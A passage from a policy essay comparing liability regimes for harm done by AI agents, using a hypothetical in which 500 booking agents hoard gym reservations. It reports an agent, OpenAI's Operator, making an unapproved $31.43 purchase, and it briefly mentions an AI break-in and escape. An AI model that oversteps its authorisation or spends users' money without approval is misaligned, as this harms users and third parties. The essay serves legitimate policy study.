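Lawmakers can treat the conditions as a minimum, as American negligence law treats most safety statutes, so meeting them would not protect a careless company from liability. The gyms would argue that anybody running 500 agents on one booking system should look at their combined effect. The company would reply that nobody in the trade had thought of it. The gyms would share the company's $50,000 if they won, getting $1,250 each, and would get nothing if they lost.

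The gyms' own booking system accepted reservations it should have refused, so a jury might blame them in part. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how the effect of shared fault varies by state. In four states and the District of Columbia, victims who are even 1% at fault recover nothing. Twelve states reduce the damages in proportion to the victim's fault. Another 33 do the same, but bar recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches a cutoff. In ten of those, a victim who bears exactly half the blame recovers nothing, while in the other 23 that victim would recover half the damages. Even under an open standard, the gyms' claim could therefore depend on a bright-line rule.

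After the first lawsuit the danger is known, and a court would very probably call a company careless for ignoring it. The chance of having to pay might well exceed 80%, which would be just enough to make the next company buy the program.

The main objection is that deployers still don't know what the law expects of them beyond the list. The reply is that the list settles the most common disputes and leaves the open question for unusual ones. Lawmakers could also limit the further duty to dangers the deployer knew or had been warned about. A hobbyist like Andrew would then have much less to fear, but the 40 gyms would probably get no compensation.

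### A safe harbour that ends liability

A safe harbour protects anyone who meets its conditions. If the protection is complete, the booking company owes nothing and the gyms bear the whole $400,000. There is little uncertainty, since the court only has to check the three conditions. The next company has no chance of having to pay, so it will not buy the program, even though everybody now knows about the danger.

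Haykel describes two bills from 2025 that would create safe harbours for developers. Under the federal RISE Act, a developer would not be liable for errors its AI makes when licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers use it, provided the developer published documentation on matters such as the system's training data, limits and known failures, and avoided reckless or fraudulent conduct. The professionals would be responsible for the advice they gave. California's SB 813 would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers after outside audits, and a certified developer could use its certificate as a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage.

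Neither bill would have protected the booking company. Its customers were not using the agent as licensed professionals, and the gyms' lost business was neither an injury nor property damage. SB 813's conditions also fit its reward poorly, because the audits would cover large risks such as cyber attacks and catastrophes, but the defence would also apply to ordinary accidents.

Haykel's other objections to SB 813 are practical. Certifying bodies need paying clients, so they may compete by being lenient. An audit may be out of date within weeks or months, and the attorney general may lack the expertise to notice. Since certification is voluntary, the riskiest developers can avoid it. Haykel also doubts that anyone yet knows which conditions make an agent safe. OpenAI gave its early agent Operator safeguards against unapproved purchases, but in February 2025 Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's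 money on eggs without approval.

Medicine offers some evidence on what such protection would do. The Oregon Medical Liability Task Force (2010) supported a federally funded project to explore protecting doctors who follow approved guidelines. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 closed claims from 2002 to 2009 to see how such a law would have changed them. It would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only 1% of claims, or about three. According to KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, 14 claims would have turned against the doctors, since a patient can also use a written guideline against a doctor who ignored it. The larger benefit might be to safety. Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability* reports that where doctors had departed from guidelines,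 the reviewers judged 63.1% of the injuries avoidable.

The study applied an imaginary law to old files, so it could not measure any change in how doctors behaved. States that tried safe harbours for doctors saw no clear effect on claims, and the programmes declined. Claims also reflect only a small part of the problem, since studies cited by the Oregon task force found that 97.5% to 98% of patients injured by negligence never filed one. The 1% figure is probably too low for agents, because a medical guideline usually covers one condition or treatment, whereas a certificate for an agent might protect its maker against almost any claim.

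Defenders of safe harbours can answer many of these objections by offering less protection. Haykel suggests covering only one setting (as the RISE Act does), capping damages, or protecting companies only against their own customers, who chose to use the agent. The last version would let the gyms sue, because they never agreed to anything. A cap of $100,000 would make no difference to a company with $50,000, so caps mainly help large developers. An expiry date would limit the harm from an outdated list. Ayres and Balkin propose a looser safe harbour for copyright, in which an AI company that made sufficient efforts to reduce infringement could claim fair use. "Sufficient" is a standard, so that version would be harder to game but less certain.

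### Compliance as a presumption of care

Lawmakers could instead tell courts to presume that a company which met the conditions took reasonable care, and let victims prove otherwise. This seems to add little, because victims in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness. The presumption matters only if the law restricts how they can do so. Texas, for instance, lets a victim overcome its presumption for products that met federal safety standards by showing either that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government.

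The gyms' case would depend on the wording of the exception. If they only had to show that the conditions were inadequate, they would win easily, since the conditions did nothing to stop 500 agents from filling the classes. But any harm that the drafters had not foreseen would then defeat the presumption, so it would protect companies only when they hardly needed it. If the gyms had to show that the company knew of a danger the list missed, they would probably lose the first case and recover nothing. They might still win if an employee had looked at the combined bookings and done nothing, because they could prove it from the complete log the company had to keep.

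Under the second wording, the next company's choice depends on how easily victims can prove what it knew. If they would succeed in seven cases out of ten, going without the program costs the company $1,750 a year, $250 less than running it.

Conversely, Haykel would have courts presume a developer liable if a victim showed that harm resulted from an agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it had complied or, where no standard existed, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. Haykel would place this burden on developers because they control the design and the safety measures, can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and hold the information that victims need. The two presumptions work well together, since a company would gain by meeting the conditions and lose by breaking them.

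Critics can object that a presumption may in practice become a safe harbour, because judges and juries will be tempted to stop inquiring once they see that the company met every condition. The best protection is to require logs that victims can read. Courts could also drop the presumption when the company has kept no usable log, which would go further than Yao's proposal to count missing logs against whoever controlled them.

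### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, the booking company has to pay even though it met every condition. Suppose the law also requires a $300,000 insurance policy. The insurer pays $300,000, the company pays its $50,000, and each gym gets $8,750 of the $10,000 it lost. The remaining $50,000 is unpaid. Courts would still have to decide whether the agent caused the loss and whether the policy covered it. Coverage may be hard to decide now that some insurers exclude harm from AI.

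The insurance matters more than the strictness of the liability. Without a policy, the gyms would share $50,000, the same amount they would share after winning a negligence case. Insurance can also give the next company a reason to install the $2,000 program. An insurer has to charge at least $15,000 a year to cover a 5% chance of paying $300,000, and the company also risks its own $50,000, which adds an expected $2,500. If the insurer drops the charge for companies that install the program, nearly every company will install it.

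| Design | Who bears the $400,000 | What stays uncertain | Next company's yearly cost without the program | Does it buy the program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rules, reasonable care above | Gyms $350,000 and company $50,000 if a court finds carelessness; otherwise gyms bear it all | What care required beyond the list | Up to $2,500 | Probably |
| Complete safe harbour | Gyms bear it all | Almost nothing | $0 | No |
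| Presumption of care | Gyms bear it all, unless they can prove that the company knew | What the company knew | About $1,750 | No |
| Strict liability, $300,000 policy | Insurer $300,000, company $50,000, gyms $50,000 | Causation, and what the policy covers | $17,500 | Yes |

The usual case for strict liability is that agents are too opaque for victims to prove fault. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this overlooks the insurance victims already have. If a company's policy covers the same losses as people's own policies, society pays for the same protection twice. People could end up worse off if the extra insurance costs more than the added safety is worth to them. The objection is strong for customers, who pay for the company's policy through the price of the agent. It is weaker for the gyms, which were not customers, and many small businesses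 have no insurance against losing members because of a booking program. As agents become common, though, more victims will also be customers of other companies that run agents, and will pay for those companies' insurance.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes limiting strict liability according to what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it, and who can insure it. By these criteria, strict liability fits poorly for an agent that gives financial advice, because most of the remaining risk is that the market falls, which the company cannot prevent and which affects all its customers at once. Logue's framework is mainly about physical harm, but by the same criteria strict liability fits the booking agent fairly well. The company can reduce the risk for $2,000, and losses at 40 gyms are small enough to insure, unless thousands of agents built on the same model cause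 such losses in the same month.

Something would still have to cover the last $50,000. Haykel describes funds that pay victims regardless of fault. An American fund for vaccine injuries has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, and a fund for oil spills pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A fund like the second suits agents better because the company may still have to repay it. Lawmakers could also require companies to contribute to a fund before they qualify for a safe harbour, so that victims of a protected company would get some compensation. In either case, somebody would have to set the contributions without much data on how often agents cause harm.

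### Matching the design to the harm

A presumption of care best suits common, well-understood harms such as wrong payments and cancelled bookings. Drafters can list most of the ways these harms happen, and a florist or a hobbyist can follow the list without a lawyer. If reservation hoarding became a familiar problem, lawmakers could add a limit on reservations to the list. A complete safe harbour would be slightly cheaper to apply, but it would protect a company that found a gap in the list and said nothing. Such a safe harbour would be easier to justify between businesses that have negotiated the risk, or where a professional actually checks the agent's work.

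Strict liability with compulsory insurance is the better choice for novel harm to strangers. Under the other designs, the victims are likely to bear the loss, because no rule will have listed the harm and a court may decide that nobody could have foreseen it. Insurers will find novel harm hard to price, but a policy limit such as $300,000 at least caps what they can lose on one company. Where no insurer will offer cover at a reasonable price, the fallback is minimum rules with a duty of reasonable care above them.

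None of the four designs is enough for a catastrophe. Once the harm would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets any larger, as Weil explains in Noema. Weil would make the company pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that arise from the same danger. The aim, according to Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is that a company should expect to pay about as much as the harm it expects to cause. In a simplified form:

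punitive damages = expected yearly harm that nobody could pay for ÷ yearly chance of a smaller accident

Suppose a laboratory's tests carry a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion, almost none of which the laboratory could pay. The expected harm from such a disaster is $1 million a year. If the tests also have a 1% yearly chance of a smaller accident costing $5 million, the punitive damages for that accident would be $100 million. The laboratory would then expect to pay $1.05 million a year in compensation and punitive damages, equal to the harm it expects to cause.

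The award is 20 times the actual loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. The award is also hard to calculate, because nobody can estimate a 1 in 100,000 risk with much confidence. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the right award is $1 billion.

A laboratory could also respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. The Hugging Face break-in seems a good candidate for such damages, since better isolation would have stopped it and would also make a much worse escape less likely. An accident caused by a typing error in a customer's invoice would not qualify.

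Weil's framework now also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). But in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability handles such risks badly if no smaller accident is likely to come first. Liability also cannot reasonably make one laboratory pay for harm done by rivals that rushed to catch up with it. For those dangers, the minimum rules need an inspector who can stop a test before it starts, as well as a court.
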